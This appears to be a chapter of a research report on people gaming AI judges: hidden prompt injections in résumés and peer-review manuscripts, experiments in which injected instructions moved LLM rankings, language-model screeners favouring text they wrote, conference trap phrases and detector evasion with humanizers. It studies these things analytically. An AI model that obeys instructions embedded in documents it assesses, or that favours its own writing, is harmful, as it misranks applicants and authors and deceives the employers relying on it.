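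An AI can conduct a job interview without judging it. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review, describes a field experiment in which Jabarian and Henkel compared 53,660 applications assigned to AI or human interviewers. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. The AI interviews led to more job offers, more people starting work and better short-term retention. But many applicants may never complete an AI interview. In an experiment reported in *Better Together* (2025), only about 25% of the applicants invited to one lasting 30 to 40 minutes did.

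### What applicants learn from a rejection

Rejected applicants usually don't learn why. Enhancv's *AI Hiring in 2026* (2026) reports a survey in which 50.5% of American job seekers said an employer had rejected them without a word in the past year, and 64% of those suspected an algorithm. Enhancv sells résumé-writing tools, but the complaint is common elsewhere. A British bartender quoted in Newswav's *Recruiters admit to using AI robots for job interviews* said an AI interviewer had given him no idea how he was coming across.

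An applicant who hears nothing cannot tell whether software rejected her, a recruiter did, or the employer had already filled the job. If she believes that AI screeners penalize career breaks, every silent rejection will seem to confirm it.

Two studies cited in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* found that applicants reacted better to an organisation when a human manager reviewed their case after an AI had rejected them. Human review improves how the process feels, but applicants still need to know why they were rejected to do better next time.

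### Hidden text in real résumés

Some applicants try to influence the software by adding hidden text to a document, which the software reads but people do not. The best evidence of how often they do this comes from Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*. They searched for hidden text in 196,682 real résumés from hireEZ, a recruiting software company, and flagged 2,030, or about 1%.

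In more than 90% of the flagged résumés, the hidden text contained only keywords and other professional details, such as lists of skills. The rest contained hidden instructions to the software, like those some academics have put in papers sent for peer review. Applicants were already hiding keywords in 2019, before employers commonly screened with language models, presumably to satisfy older software that searched for matching terms.

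In one of the two collections of résumés, which runs from July 2019 to December 2025, the share flagged for hidden text stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% until the end of 2023, was about 1.2% throughout 2024, and fell to 0.67% by the second half of 2025. Zhang and colleagues suggest that publicity about hiding text caused the rise and that fear of getting caught caused the fall, but neither explanation has direct evidence. The share could also have fallen because applicants found ways to hide text that the detector misses. In the other collection, which covers July 2024 to November 2025, the estimated number of résumés with hidden text kept growing even as their share fell, because total applications grew faster.

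Zhang and colleagues built two detectors. The faster one picks out text that a person probably could not see, then uses a language model to assess whether the applicant hid it deliberately. The other is slower and compares an image of the page with the text software extracts from it. They tested both by running them on 62,029 résumés and reading samples by hand.

| Detectors' verdict | Résumés | Read by hand | Deliberate hidden text found |
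|---|---|---|---|
| Both flagged it | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Only the fast detector flagged it | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Only the image detector flagged it | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither flagged it | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

The researchers used only the fast detector for the full count. The table implies that about 86% of its flags were correct, so around 1,750 of the 2,030 flagged résumés probably had deliberate hidden text.

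The number of cases the detectors missed is harder to estimate. Finding none in 100 "clean" résumés is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%, or about 1,800 of the 61,151 résumés. The two detectors together found roughly 720 real cases in the same group, so the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to about 4%. The check also left out about a quarter of that collection, mostly because the image detector ran out of time on very long résumés.

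Steven Jiang, a co-author of the paper, works for hireEZ, which supplied the résumés and has built both detectors into its products, so the company gains if employers believe that hidden text is common and that its detectors work. However, the 1% estimate is modest, and the researchers published their code, although privacy rules and contracts prevent them from releasing the résumés.

Survey figures are much higher. According to SelectSoftware Reviews' *AI recruiting statistics*, 41% of candidates admit to having put hidden instructions in résumés. The survey would count someone who did so once, even if all their other résumés were clean, but that alone could hardly explain such a large gap. The measured figure deserves far more weight because it comes from the résumés themselves.

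### Whether hidden instructions change the ranking

The hireEZ data do not include who got an interview, so they cannot show whether hidden text helped anyone. Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, tested its effect in a laboratory. They gave a language model ten invented résumés for one IT support job and asked it to rank them. Some résumés included a short extra passage that either praised the candidate or told the model to favour her, but added no qualifications.

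When only one of ten equally qualified candidates had an instruction in their résumé, that candidate rose an average of 4.1 places with the model DeepSeek-V3.2 and 2.4 with GPT-4o-mini. Praise was as effective as an instruction with DeepSeek-V3.2 but had little effect with GPT-4o-mini.

The advantage shrank as more candidates added the passage, and it was close to zero once about 80% of them had. As in a feed, a candidate can move up only by passing another, so the average gain is zero if everyone adds it.

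Baxi and colleagues also mixed five candidates who had ten years of experience with five who had five years. They conclude that differences in quality limit manipulation on average, but their results for weaker candidates are more worrying. On DeepSeek-V3.2, a single weaker candidate with an instruction rose by an average of 6.5 places. Before the instruction, the five weaker candidates could average no lower than eighth place, so with it they must have ranked first or second on average, ahead of candidates with twice their experience.

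These results show that a model can be swayed, but they give little indication of how often this happens in real hiring. The experiment covered one job, two models and résumés that were otherwise almost identical. It tested praise and instructions, whereas most hidden text in real résumés consists of keywords. The effect also depends heavily on the system around the model. In *Can AI Judge You?*, requests embedded in résumés succeeded about 96% of the time without safeguards and less than 6% of the time when the system clearly separated the résumé from the employer's instructions.

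### When only the wording changes

An applicant can also affect her result without hiding or inventing anything. In a September 2026 audit, Chen and Xiao measured how often a change of presentation alone changes a screener's decision. They used 102 invented candidates for 17 occupations, each with up to five versions of the same résumé. Each model scored every version separately, and the researchers then compared candidates in pairs. Replacing the original résumés with rewritten ones changed which candidate came out ahead in 28.5% to 45.6% of comparisons, depending on the model.

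A change was not necessarily an error, because it could correct an earlier mistake or turn a tie into a narrow lead. But in about four fifths of the pairs, one candidate was stronger by design, so a reliable screener should have kept her ahead in both versions. The best model picked the stronger candidate 78% of the time and still changed its answer in 29.6% of comparisons. Two simple keyword-matching programs changed theirs in only about 5%, but they picked the stronger candidate less than half the time.

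The audit measured how often decisions changed, not whether a particular style tended to do better, so it is not evidence that polishing a résumé helps on average. For an applicant near the cut-off, the choice of template may matter as much as a real difference in skill, without her ever knowing. The audit used small, openly available models, and larger commercial ones may be more consistent.

### Screeners that prefer AI writing

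Far more applicants use AI to write their applications than hide text in them. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) note in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* that a majority of job seekers report using such tools. Using them is generally lawful, and an applicant who checks the result may be describing herself accurately. The AI-written text can still give her an advantage if the screener is also a language model.

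Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 résumés that people had written before AI writing tools were common. They had several language models write a new summary paragraph for each, leaving the rest unchanged. Each model then compared its own summary with the human one and picked the stronger.

Most of the larger models had a self-preference of 67% to 82% after the researchers controlled for measurable features such as length, tone and vocabulary. Self-preference is how often a model chose its own summary minus how often it chose the human-written one, so 82% means that it chose its own 91% of the time and the human-written one 9%. The three models that the researchers compared with human readers also tended to choose their own summaries when those readers thought the human-written ones were better.

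Xu and colleagues then simulated shortlists in 24 occupations. Candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates who wrote their own summaries. Instructing the model to ignore who had written the text reduced its preference for its own writing, from 79% to 30% in one case but only from 72% to 60% in another. Combining the main model's votes with those of two small models that had little self-preference cut the preference by at least 60%.

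The results exaggerate the likely effect on a whole application, because the models saw only the summaries and had to choose one. Pagan and colleagues came closer to real screening. They had eleven models write cover letters for 500 combinations of candidate and job, and nine of those models score the applications from 1 to 10. When the screeners saw only the letters, the average advantage of the most favoured writing model was 0.45 points. When they also saw the CV, the largest advantage fell to 0.12 points.

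Small differences can still matter near the cut-off. In the worst combination of writing models, about two of the 25 stronger candidates for a job lost their places to weaker ones because of the model that wrote their letters. Random variation in the scores displaced about two more even when everyone used the same model.

Pagan and colleagues worry that poorer applicants will suffer, because small models that run on a laptop wrote the least favoured letters. That concern applies only to applicants who cannot use better models for free through ordinary chatbots, and many can. Measurable features of the writing accounted for almost all of the differences in how the screeners judged letters, so they did not seem to be recognising a particular brand of AI. The most important feature was how closely a letter matched the job advertisement.

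### Whether cover letters still tell employers anything

A cover letter that closely matches the advertisement used to be useful evidence about an applicant because it took effort to write. Economists call this a signal, and it works if good candidates find the effort more worthwhile than weak ones do. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) tested whether AI has removed the signal, using applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com.

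Before language models became common, a proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chance of getting the job as much as cutting her price by $26, on a site where bids in the sample ranged from $30 to $250. Workers who put more effort into their proposals were also more likely to complete the job successfully. Once language models were common, employers gave tailoring much less weight, and it no longer predicted successful work.

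Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which proposals carried no information. Employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. These widely quoted figures come from the simulation, not from observed hiring. The simulation assumes that employers can judge ability only from prices and other visible characteristics, such as a worker's reputation on the site, and these explained little of the difference in ability.

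Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same site after it introduced an AI writing tool in April 2023. Only members at certain paid levels could use it, so the researchers could compare them with other workers. Access made cover letters more tailored, especially for people who had previously written generic ones. The correlation between tailoring and getting an employer's reply then fell by 52%.

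Employers relied more on evidence that is harder to produce with a chatbot. The link between replies and a worker's reputation score, which summarises past work on the site, grew by 22%. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or wages, although their data end only five months after the launch. The shift may have hurt capable newcomers, who had no past work to show. Workers who spent longer editing the AI's draft received more offers. This suggests that effort still helped, though these workers may also have spent longer on jobs that suited them.

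These employers noticed that tailored letters had become less informative and adjusted within a month. A language model with a fixed prompt will not adjust in this way. The screeners that Pagan and colleagues tested in 2026 still gave more weight to a letter's similarity to the job advertisement than to any other feature. An employer who replaces a recruiter with such a model may therefore go back to rewarding tailoring, which experienced employers have learned to discount.

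### What employers have to disclose

The European Union's AI Act treats software that filters applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. From December 2027, employers will have to tell candidates when such a system makes or helps make decisions about them. EU lawmakers postponed this duty from August 2026. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them. Since August 2026, a separate rule has required developers to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI, unless it is obvious. That should cover AI interviewers.

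Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law on tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement in hiring and promotion. Employers must obtain an independent audit for bias every year and publish a summary. At least ten business days before using the tool, they must also notify candidates who live in the city and tell them which qualifications and characteristics it will assess. Employers may conclude that the law does not apply if they decide that their tool only informs a recruiter's judgement.

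State laws differ in what employers must disclose about their use of AI. Illinois requires employers to give notice when they use AI in recruitment, hiring or promotion. An older Illinois law requires employers that use AI to analyse video interviews to explain beforehand how the AI works and what general characteristics it evaluates, and to get the applicant's consent. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that required employers to give rejected applicants the main reasons for a decision, but then postponed its start.

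SHRM lists 15 states that had state or local laws on AI in employment at the time of its survey. In states with such laws, 57% of HR professionals did not know about them, and only 12% said they had put policies in place to comply. Recruiting Headlines' *63% of Job Seekers Have Faced an AI Interview* reports that 70% of the job seekers in Greenhouse's survey said nobody had clearly told them in advance that an AI would be involved.

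### Whether disclosure helps honest applicants or invites gaming

Xu and colleagues want employers to disclose whether they use AI to screen résumés and what safeguards they have. Honest applicants could benefit because many now have to guess, and people in the Nairobi experiment often guessed wrong when they could not see the formula. An applicant might leave out a certificate because she thinks any recruiter would assume she has it, but the software counts it as missing.

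However, applicants can easily copy criteria that an employer publishes. A job advertisement is already a public list of criteria, and on Freelancer.com, a tool that tailored cover letters to advertisements with one click made a close match between the two much less informative. Disclosing more detailed criteria could make other parts of an application less informative too. Some applicants would also lie outright.

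Whether an employer benefits from disclosing what its software looks for depends largely on whether it can check what applicants say. Suppose 30 of 100 applicants hold a required licence, but ten of the 30 fail to mention it. Without disclosure, the software passes 20 people, all of them qualified. If the employer announces that the software looks for the licence, all 30 mention it, and perhaps seven of the other 70 falsely claim to have it, so the software passes 37. An employer who checks licences can remove the seven and gain ten qualified candidates. If the criterion were "strong communicator", the employer would have no register to check, and most of the 100 could claim it at no risk.

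The amount of detail disclosed also matters. Telling applicants only that an AI will assess them may be the least useful disclosure, because it prompts them to act on their own theories about what the AI favors, as with the AI assessment effect. Publishing the exact prompt would let an applicant practice on a copy of the AI until she passed. New York's requirement to name the qualifications and characteristics being assessed falls between the two. It helps honest applicants prepare while revealing little about how the software weighs each one.

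Pagan and colleagues considered a similar risk, that applicants could use their published results to choose a writing model. They judged the risk modest because models' preferences change with each update, but this reasoning holds only if employers update their screening models.

Explaining a decision after a rejection is less risky, since the applicant can no longer change that application. She might learn that the software had missed her licence, and ask for a correction or state the licence more clearly next time. If many employers use the same model with similar prompts, however, applicants could share their explanations online, much as creators pool their results on forums, and gradually work out what the model rewards.

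## Field evidence from grading and peer review

Testing companies used software to score essays long before employers used language models to evaluate résumés, and researchers have studied ways to fool essay-scoring software since at least 2001. Students and scholars now face both AI that marks their work and AI that estimates whether a person wrote it.

### Essays that only a machine would like

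Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE, an American test for admission to graduate school, scores essays with a program called e-rater. The program measures features that tend to accompany good writing, such as few grammar errors, long or rare words and varied sentences, and combines them in a weighted sum, much as X's ranker combines its predictions. *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018) explains that length often counts in such programs because people who write well under time pressure also tend to write more. Length therefore indicates quality fairly well until students start padding their essays.

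Cahill and colleagues, two of whom worked at ETS, also review earlier attempts to fool scoring software. In 2001 Powers and others asked experts to write essays that e-rater would misjudge. The experts found it easier to get a score that was too high than one that was too low, and repeating the same paragraphs was enough to get a score that was too high. By 2014 crude tricks worked less well. Bejar and others replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms, and 80% to 90% of the scores stayed the same.

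Les Perelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology challenged automated essay scoring with the BABEL Generator, a program that turns a few keywords into grammatical nonsense full of unusual words. Given "snow" and "holidays", it produced "Why is holiday so boisterous to gluttony?" In 2014 Perelman pasted a BABEL essay into MY Access!, a writing tutor that used the same scoring technology as the GMAT, the business-school admission test. The essay scored 5.4 out of 6, according to Business Insider's *This Software Can Write A Grade-A College Paper*. *BABEL Generator* reports consistently high scores on every scoring program Perelman tried, including e-rater. For later tests he made longer essays by shuffling together the sentences of two short ones. E-rater still gave higher scores for length, extra paragraphs and rare words, and it missed some glaring grammatical mistakes, according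 to a summary by the NEPC, an education policy centre at the University of Colorado.

ETS responded with a detector, which Cahill and colleagues trained on BABEL essays and genuine ones. The detector separated the two perfectly. They then ran it on 434,656 essays from real tests, and it flagged 76, about one in 5,700. Human graders had already given all 76 the lowest mark or no mark.

Perelman, in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, replied that the detector "solves a problem that does not exist", because he had built BABEL for research and students could not use it in an exam. Cahill and colleagues agree that no student is likely to write such gibberish in a test. The disagreement is about milder gaming. Perelman claims that students can add the features e-rater rewards to any paper, however incoherent. The 76 flagged essays are no evidence about a student who writes sensibly but adds two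 empty paragraphs and a few memorised long words. The synonym experiment suggests that the long words alone would rarely help her, but it did not test the padding.

The GRE also has a safeguard against nonsense that e-rater scores highly, because e-rater gives only one of the two scores for each essay and a person gives the other.

Automated marks can resemble human marks across a batch of essays even when individual marks differ. Defenders of automated scoring point to the resemblance, and researchers at the University of Akron found little difference between the two across large batches in 2012. But if a teacher gives two essays 3 and 5, and the software gives them 5 and 3, the averages are identical. Barkaoui and Woodworth describe a comparison by Ramineni and Williamson (2018) in which e-rater was more lenient than people on language errors, gave too much credit for organisation and development,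 and occasionally gave too little for content. Agreement on ordinary essays is also a poor predictor of agreement once students write for the software, because padding breaks the link between length and ability that produced the agreement. Critics in Australia objected to plans to use software to score writing in the national school tests, and the authorities postponed the plans indefinitely.

### Grading by language model

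A language model can take account of what an essay means, so nonsense like BABEL's should fool it less easily. Institutions have still been cautious about automating grading. Texas has used software to score most written answers in its state tests since December 2023, and people rescore about a quarter of them. The state's education agency has stressed that the program is not a chatbot. Virginia Tech announced in 2025 that an AI model would replace one of the two people who read each applicant's essays. If the model and the remaining reader differ by more than two points on a 12-point scale, a second person reads the essays.

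General-purpose models agree only roughly with human graders. In 2024, Matthew Johnson and Mo Zhang of ETS had GPT-4o score about 13,000 essays by American school pupils without showing it any marked examples. Its marks averaged about 0.9 points below those of human graders on a six-point scale. The gap was about 1.1 points for Asian American pupils, so adding 0.9 to every mark would correct the overall average but still leave these pupils about 0.2 points below the marks human graders gave them.

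There are several ways to get a higher mark from a language model without doing better work. ChatGPT gave longer captions higher scores in the caption experiment, and models that screen résumés are influenced by wording and layout and often favor text they generated. If the same is true of coursework, a student could gain marks by having the model that grades her essay rewrite it first, though nobody has shown that this works in a real course. It is also unclear whether a more confident tone would help, but a student with access to the grading model could test this in an afternoon.

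There is little evidence that students have learned to write for AI graders. They have certainly learned to write for AI detectors.

### Students who rewrite honest work

An AI detector estimates whether a language model wrote a text. It is an AI judge because a teacher who sees a high score may refuse to mark the work or accuse the student of cheating. *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing*, a study of detector reports, starts from the premise that a single percentage can change how a teacher reads a paper.

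AI detectors make more mistakes on some groups' writing than on others'. *Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education* (2026) cites a study in which detectors flagged over 60% of English-test essays by non-native speakers as AI-written, but less than 10% of essays by native speakers. One likely reason is that people with a smaller vocabulary choose more predictable words, as language models do.

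Detectors also differ greatly. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) used 135,389 manuscripts by non-native writers, each paired with the version that a professional English editor had returned. Across the 13 detectors they tried, the share of human-written texts wrongly flagged as AI-written ranged from 0% to 100%. The same edits raised the score on some detectors and lowered it on others.

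Even a low error rate adds up for a student who hands in many essays. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of honest work, a student who submits eight essays a year for three years has a 21% chance of at least one false flag. At 0.1%, the chance is about 2%.

Many students know about this risk. The Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank, surveyed 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates for its *Student Generative AI Survey 2026*, sponsored by the education technology company Kortext. Fear of being accused of cheating put 42% of them off using AI, according to The Star's *AI use by undergraduate students is nearly universal, survey suggests* (2026), although 95% had used it to help with assessed work. The Decoder's *95% of UK students now use AI* quotes one student who had never written an assignment with AI but described a "constant worry" about detection.

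In a YouGov poll for Studiosity, which sells study support to universities, 75% of students who used AI reported some stress about detectors wrongly flagging them. The figure was 81% for international students and 74% for domestic ones, according to FE News' *UK Student AI Use Hits 71% as 75% Face 'AI Detector Anxiety'* (2026). Times Higher Education's *Fear of being flagged by AI detectors drives stress among students* reports that students who had used AI only a few times were more likely to feel stressed than regular users. If stress were mainly a sign of guilt, one would expect regular users to be more stressed.

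These surveys measure fear, while the evidence that honest students change their writing comes from interviews and teachers' accounts. In To Vima's *Students are humanizing their writing by putting it through AI*, Miles Pulvers, a 21-year-old at Northeastern University, says he never uses AI to write essays but runs every one through a detector before submitting it. NBC News' *To avoid accusations of AI cheating, college students are turning to AI* describes several students who say they use no AI but pay for "humanizers", programs that suggest changes to make a text look less machine-made and can cost around $20 a month. Jacobs's *Students are learning to write for AI detectors, not for humans* reports that some of the strongest writers tone down their style. In *AI detection pushed my students to use AI*, a college teacher describes a student who feared that professors at her new college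 would distrust her confident prose, so she asked Google's Gemini what makes instructors suspicious. She told her teacher she felt as if she were cheating.

These students are gaming by the definition used for creators, even though they were already honest, which is what a detector should measure. They bear the social burden that Milli and colleagues describe, which probably falls most heavily on non-native writers.

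A controlled experiment suggests that the threat of detection may change people's writing less than these accounts imply. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), researchers gave writers a chatbot and warned some of them that detection software would scan the result. Both groups relied on the chatbot almost entirely. The overlap between its text and theirs scored 0.953 for the warned writers and 0.978 for the others. The two groups' styles were also indistinguishable, and readers who tried to pick out the warned writers did only a few percentage points better than chance. Because everyone relied on a chatbot, the experiment can't show how a warning affects people who write for themselves. Repeating it without the chatbot would help settle how common defensive rewriting is.

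### Testing drafts until the score falls

Some students now have something close to a creator's analytics, because online sellers offer reports from the AI detection tool their university uses, for a few dollars each or by monthly subscription. According to Times Higher Education's *Universities must help shut down the illicit AI detection economy*, buyers edit the essay before submitting it officially, and some buy several reports, changing the text until the score drops. It isn't clear how the sellers get access to the tool.

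The student has to test on the detector her university uses, however. Park and colleagues found that the same edits move different detectors in opposite directions, so rewriting her essay to pass a free online detector could make her university's software more likely to flag it.

The market for humanizers, which reword text to evade AI detectors, favours people who did use AI. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that light editing of the kind many courses permit often triggered flags, yet detectors caught less than 4% of AI-written abstracts after a humanizer processed them. The study used one humanizer and two commercial detectors, and did not check whether the altered text kept its scientific meaning. If the pattern holds more widely, detectors mainly catch people who don't try to evade them, along with some who broke no rules.

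Chopra (2026) describes in *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors* how American universities were turning away from AI detectors by October 2026, even though chatbots can produce a credible answer to almost any written assignment in seconds. Without detectors, honest students have less reason to rewrite their work to avoid being flagged, but cheating also becomes less risky.

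### Hidden instructions to AI reviewers

In peer review, a journal or conference sends a manuscript to experts and relies on their reports. Many reviewers are short of time, and some hand the job to a chatbot, often against the rules. That gives authors a reason to write for chatbots.

In July 2025 Nikkei Asia reported that 17 papers on the preprint site arXiv contained instructions to AI reviewers, hidden from people in white text or tiny type. The lead authors came from 14 institutions, including Waseda University in Japan, KAIST in South Korea and Columbia University in the United States, according to the report as quoted in Schneier's *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers*. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched again and found 18 such papers. Ten contained only a request for a positive review, three contained an instruction to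 recommend acceptance, and two contained both. The other three contained an outline for the review, with strengths to praise and "very minor and easily fixable" weaknesses to mention.

The true number is probably higher. The searches could find only instructions that authors had left in public copies, and an author could easily include one in the copy sent to reviewers and delete it before posting. Lin found no such instructions on four preprint sites that serve mostly other fields, which suggests that the practice had not spread far beyond computer science.

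The instructions can work. Lin cites an experiment in which text planted in a manuscript raised the average score a language model gave from 5.34 to 7.99. In his own test, however, a hidden instruction had no effect when the user explicitly asked the model for criticism. The benefit to an author therefore depends on whether the reviewer uses a chatbot and what the reviewer types.

Some authors admitted that the practice was inappropriate, and one planned to withdraw a paper. Another defended it as a way to catch "lazy reviewers" who used AI against the rules. Lin objects that a real trap would not benefit its author. It could tell the model to review a completely different paper, which would expose the reviewer without raising the score, whereas all 18 instructions asked for praise.

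Lin is less sure that all the authors meant to cheat. Seven papers contained an identical sentence, so the authors had probably copied it from each other or from a common source. Philosophy News describes an author who got the idea from a post on X and added an instruction without consulting the co-authors. A conference then rejected the paper for misconduct. These shared tips resemble the gossip that Bishop found among beauty vloggers, except that a vlogger who follows a bad tip usually loses only some views.

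### How the machine-learning conferences responded

Three large machine learning conferences, ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS, receive many of the papers at risk. ICML learned of hidden requests for favourable reviews only after it had chosen the papers for its 2025 meeting. It found a handful among the accepted papers and let those papers stand, because the meeting was about a week away and authors had probably booked their travel. ICML's *Publication Ethics* now treats such a request as scientific misconduct. It answers the lazy-reviewer defence by analogy with bribery, where an author who offers a reviewer a bribe is guilty even if the reviewer does not accept it. ICLR adopted a similar rule for 2026 and calls such a request attempted collusion. If the request works, ICLR also holds the reviewer responsible.

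ICML allows hidden text that only detects AI use, and its organisers used some in 2026. They let reviewers choose between a policy that banned language models and one that permitted limited help. They then hid an instruction in every submitted paper telling a model to include two phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, which gives over 14 billion possible pairs, so a reviewer was very unlikely to write the right two by accident. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001. A person also checked each flagged review.

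ICML used trap phrases to catch 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use AI but did so in 795 reviews, about 1% of all reviews. Of these reviewers, 398 were reviewing because they had submitted papers of their own, and ICML rejected 497 papers as a result. The method catches only careless people, since anyone who rewrites the model's text will probably remove the phrases. Hundreds of machine learning experts still pasted in a chatbot's answer, even though the penalty was severe and news of the trap was public for almost the whole reviewing period.

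NeurIPS used hidden text in the same way in 2026. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, found the instructions in the first paper he was reviewing and rejected it because he assumed that the authors had planted them. He reversed his decision after finding the same kind of text in a second paper (*Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, The Transmitter, 2026). Auer objects that the trap treats reviewers as suspects. Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML, says it had overwhelming support from researchers tired of AI-written reviews.

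NeurIPS also used an AI detector to help judge authors in the position paper track of its 2026 conference. The track, for papers that argue for a point of view, required people to write the text and use AI only for light editing. The chairs ran the submissions through Pangram, a commercial detector that splits a paper into passages and reports the percentage it classes as AI-written. They rejected 178 papers, or 18.4%, and asked authors for evidence about another 123.

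| Share of passages flagged | Further condition | Papers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None | 77 | Rejected |
| 80% or more | An author had several solo papers, or another rejection | 79 | Rejected |
| 50% or more | Authors declared no AI use, or declared nothing | 22 | Rejected |
| 80% to 90% | None | 123 | Evidence required |

The NeurIPS (2026) chairs checked for errors by running Pangram on 159 papers from a 2022 conference, before ChatGPT existed, and none scored 50% or more. They also had a language model proofread or lightly edit passages from ten older papers, and Pangram flagged none of them. These results are reassuring about fully human writing but are weaker evidence about edited writing, because a detector that wrongly flagged a quarter of edited passages would still have about a 6% chance of flagging none in ten. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*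 tested an earlier version of Pangram on abstracts that a model had refined, and found that it often flagged them.

The 50% rule punishes false declarations, but it also sets the lowest threshold for an author who truthfully declares that she used no AI. If the detector mistakes her style for AI writing, she would have been safer claiming some light AI editing.

Authors asked for evidence had to provide the paper's version history from before and after they used AI. NeurIPS expects such records to become normal. Authors judged this way may therefore change how they work as well as what they write, for instance by keeping every draft online. Such a record is harder to fake than a low detector score, and keeping it doesn't require honest authors to write worse.

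Another conference, held by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, has officially given every paper an AI-written review alongside the human ones since its 2026 meeting. The AI gives no score and people make the decision, which limits what an author can gain by tailoring a paper to the AI reviewer.

### How a classroom differs from a feed

A student may be able to learn what an AI grader rewards faster than a creator can learn what a recommendation algorithm rewards. The grader can return comments that show which part of the rubric she lost marks on, while a view count comes with no explanation. If her teacher allows resubmission, she can also revise the same piece of work and see its new mark, whereas Choi's YouTube creators could only compare one video with the next.

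Classmates can also compare notes on the same assignment, with much less noise than in creators' forums. When a teacher marks against a fixed rubric, they have less reason than creators to keep a trick secret, because they aren't competing with each other. A whole class can gain from the same trick, and the only sign may be that everyone's marks have risen. If the teacher grades on a curve, so that only a set share of students can get the top mark, the students are competing again.

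No one has yet measured the effect on learning, which matters most. Detailed comments and a chance to resubmit could make students better writers, or could teach them only what one model scores highly. Marks from the same AI grader can't distinguish these outcomes, since both would raise them. Students' opinions don't settle the question either. In HEPI's survey, 49% said AI had improved their experience as students, while one wrote, "I'm not using my brain at all." Defensive rewriting raises a similar question, because a good writer who spends a year making her sentences plainer for a detector may become clearer or may stop trying anything difficult. Researchers could test these effects by randomly assigning some classes to AI grading or detection, then having every class write a supervised essay by hand, which teachers would mark without knowing which class it came from.

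## Field evidence from work under automated oversight

When software analyses every call, a call centre agent cannot revise the work before it is judged, as a student can with an essay. In a survey of nearly 1,300 American workers, the Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2024) found that more than two thirds reported some form of automated monitoring. About a third said that software managed their tasks or schedules.

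Workers who know that a machine is checking them may do better work, shift their effort to whatever the machine measures, or choose whatever is least likely to get them into trouble. An employer's figures often don't show which of these happened, since a shorter call may mean that a call-center agent solved the problem faster or hurried the customer off the line. These responses are easier to tell apart in professional tennis, because cameras record whether each officiating decision was right.

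### Tennis umpires after electronic line review

In March 2006 a men's professional tennis tournament in Florida became the first on its tour to let players challenge line calls with Hawk-Eye, a camera system that reconstructs where the ball landed. Its makers report an average error of 3.6 mm. Umpires still make the first call without seeing Hawk-Eye's result. If a player challenges, a large screen shows the crowd where the ball landed, and the system overturns the call if it was wrong. Players get two or three challenges per set and lose one only when they are wrong.

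*Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024, revised November 2026) compared 109 tennis matches played before Hawk-Eye review of umpires' calls began with 589 played under it. Hawk-Eye had already recorded ball positions at some earlier tournaments, so the researchers could judge both sets of matches by the same standard. They worked out the umpires' first calls from the ball positions and challenge records, and checked their method against video.

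| First calls per 100 balls landing within 100 mm of a line | Before review | Under review |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly called in | 5.61 | 6.19 |
| Wrongly called out | 8.28 | 6.27 |
| All mistakes | 13.89 | 12.46 |

Adjusted for differences such as ball speed and score, umpires' overall mistake rate fell by 1.1 percentage points, which could be chance. There was no sign that umpires took less care overall because Hawk-Eye would catch their errors. The kinds of mistakes they made changed much more. Among balls landing up to 20 mm outside the line, the share wrongly called in rose by 8.6 points, from about 25%, while among balls up to 20 mm inside it, the share wrongly called out fell by 4.1 points.

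The likely reason is that some corrections are more awkward than others. If an umpire wrongly lets a rally continue, Hawk-Eye shows that the ball was out, and the challenger normally wins the point. If an umpire wrongly stops a rally, the chair umpire has to decide whether to award the point or replay it, and the players may dispute that decision too. Challenges corrected 33.8% of wrong "in" calls and 21.6% of wrong "out" calls, so umpires who only wanted fewer reversals should have leaned toward "out". Instead they leaned toward "in", where Hawk-Eye reversed their mistakes more often but the corrections were easier to settle.

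After a reversal, they also tended to avoid repeating the same kind of mistake on later close calls in the match. This shift was 8.9 points larger when the mistake had been a wrong "out". The evidence is only suggestive because players choose which calls to challenge.

The overall result also has limits. Tournaments did not adopt Hawk-Eye at random, and most of the matches without review came earlier. When Almog and colleagues compared only tournaments observed both with and without review, the shift was about 30% smaller and no longer statistically significant. Nobody had reviewed line calls this way before, so umpires might have reacted similarly to a human reviewing video replays. An official involved in introducing Hawk-Eye said that nobody had told umpires to call more balls in.

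Accuracy can also improve on average while getting worse where the task is hardest. The mistake rate rose by 7.3 percentage points on serves landing within 20 mm of a line, but fell by about two points on both serves and other shots landing 20 to 100 mm away.

An employer deciding whether to buy a review system therefore needs to predict how it will change staff behavior. If tennis umpires had kept making their old mistakes, the observed rates of correction would have left 10.20 mistakes per 100 close calls. The actual figure was 9.02, so if all mistakes matter equally, review helped more than forecast. But if a wrong "in" call does more than about four times the harm of a wrong "out" call, review helped less than forecast. Such a ratio is unlikely in tennis but quite possible in a hospital, where missing a disease can do far more harm than ordering an unnecessary test.

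### When the machine defines the right answer

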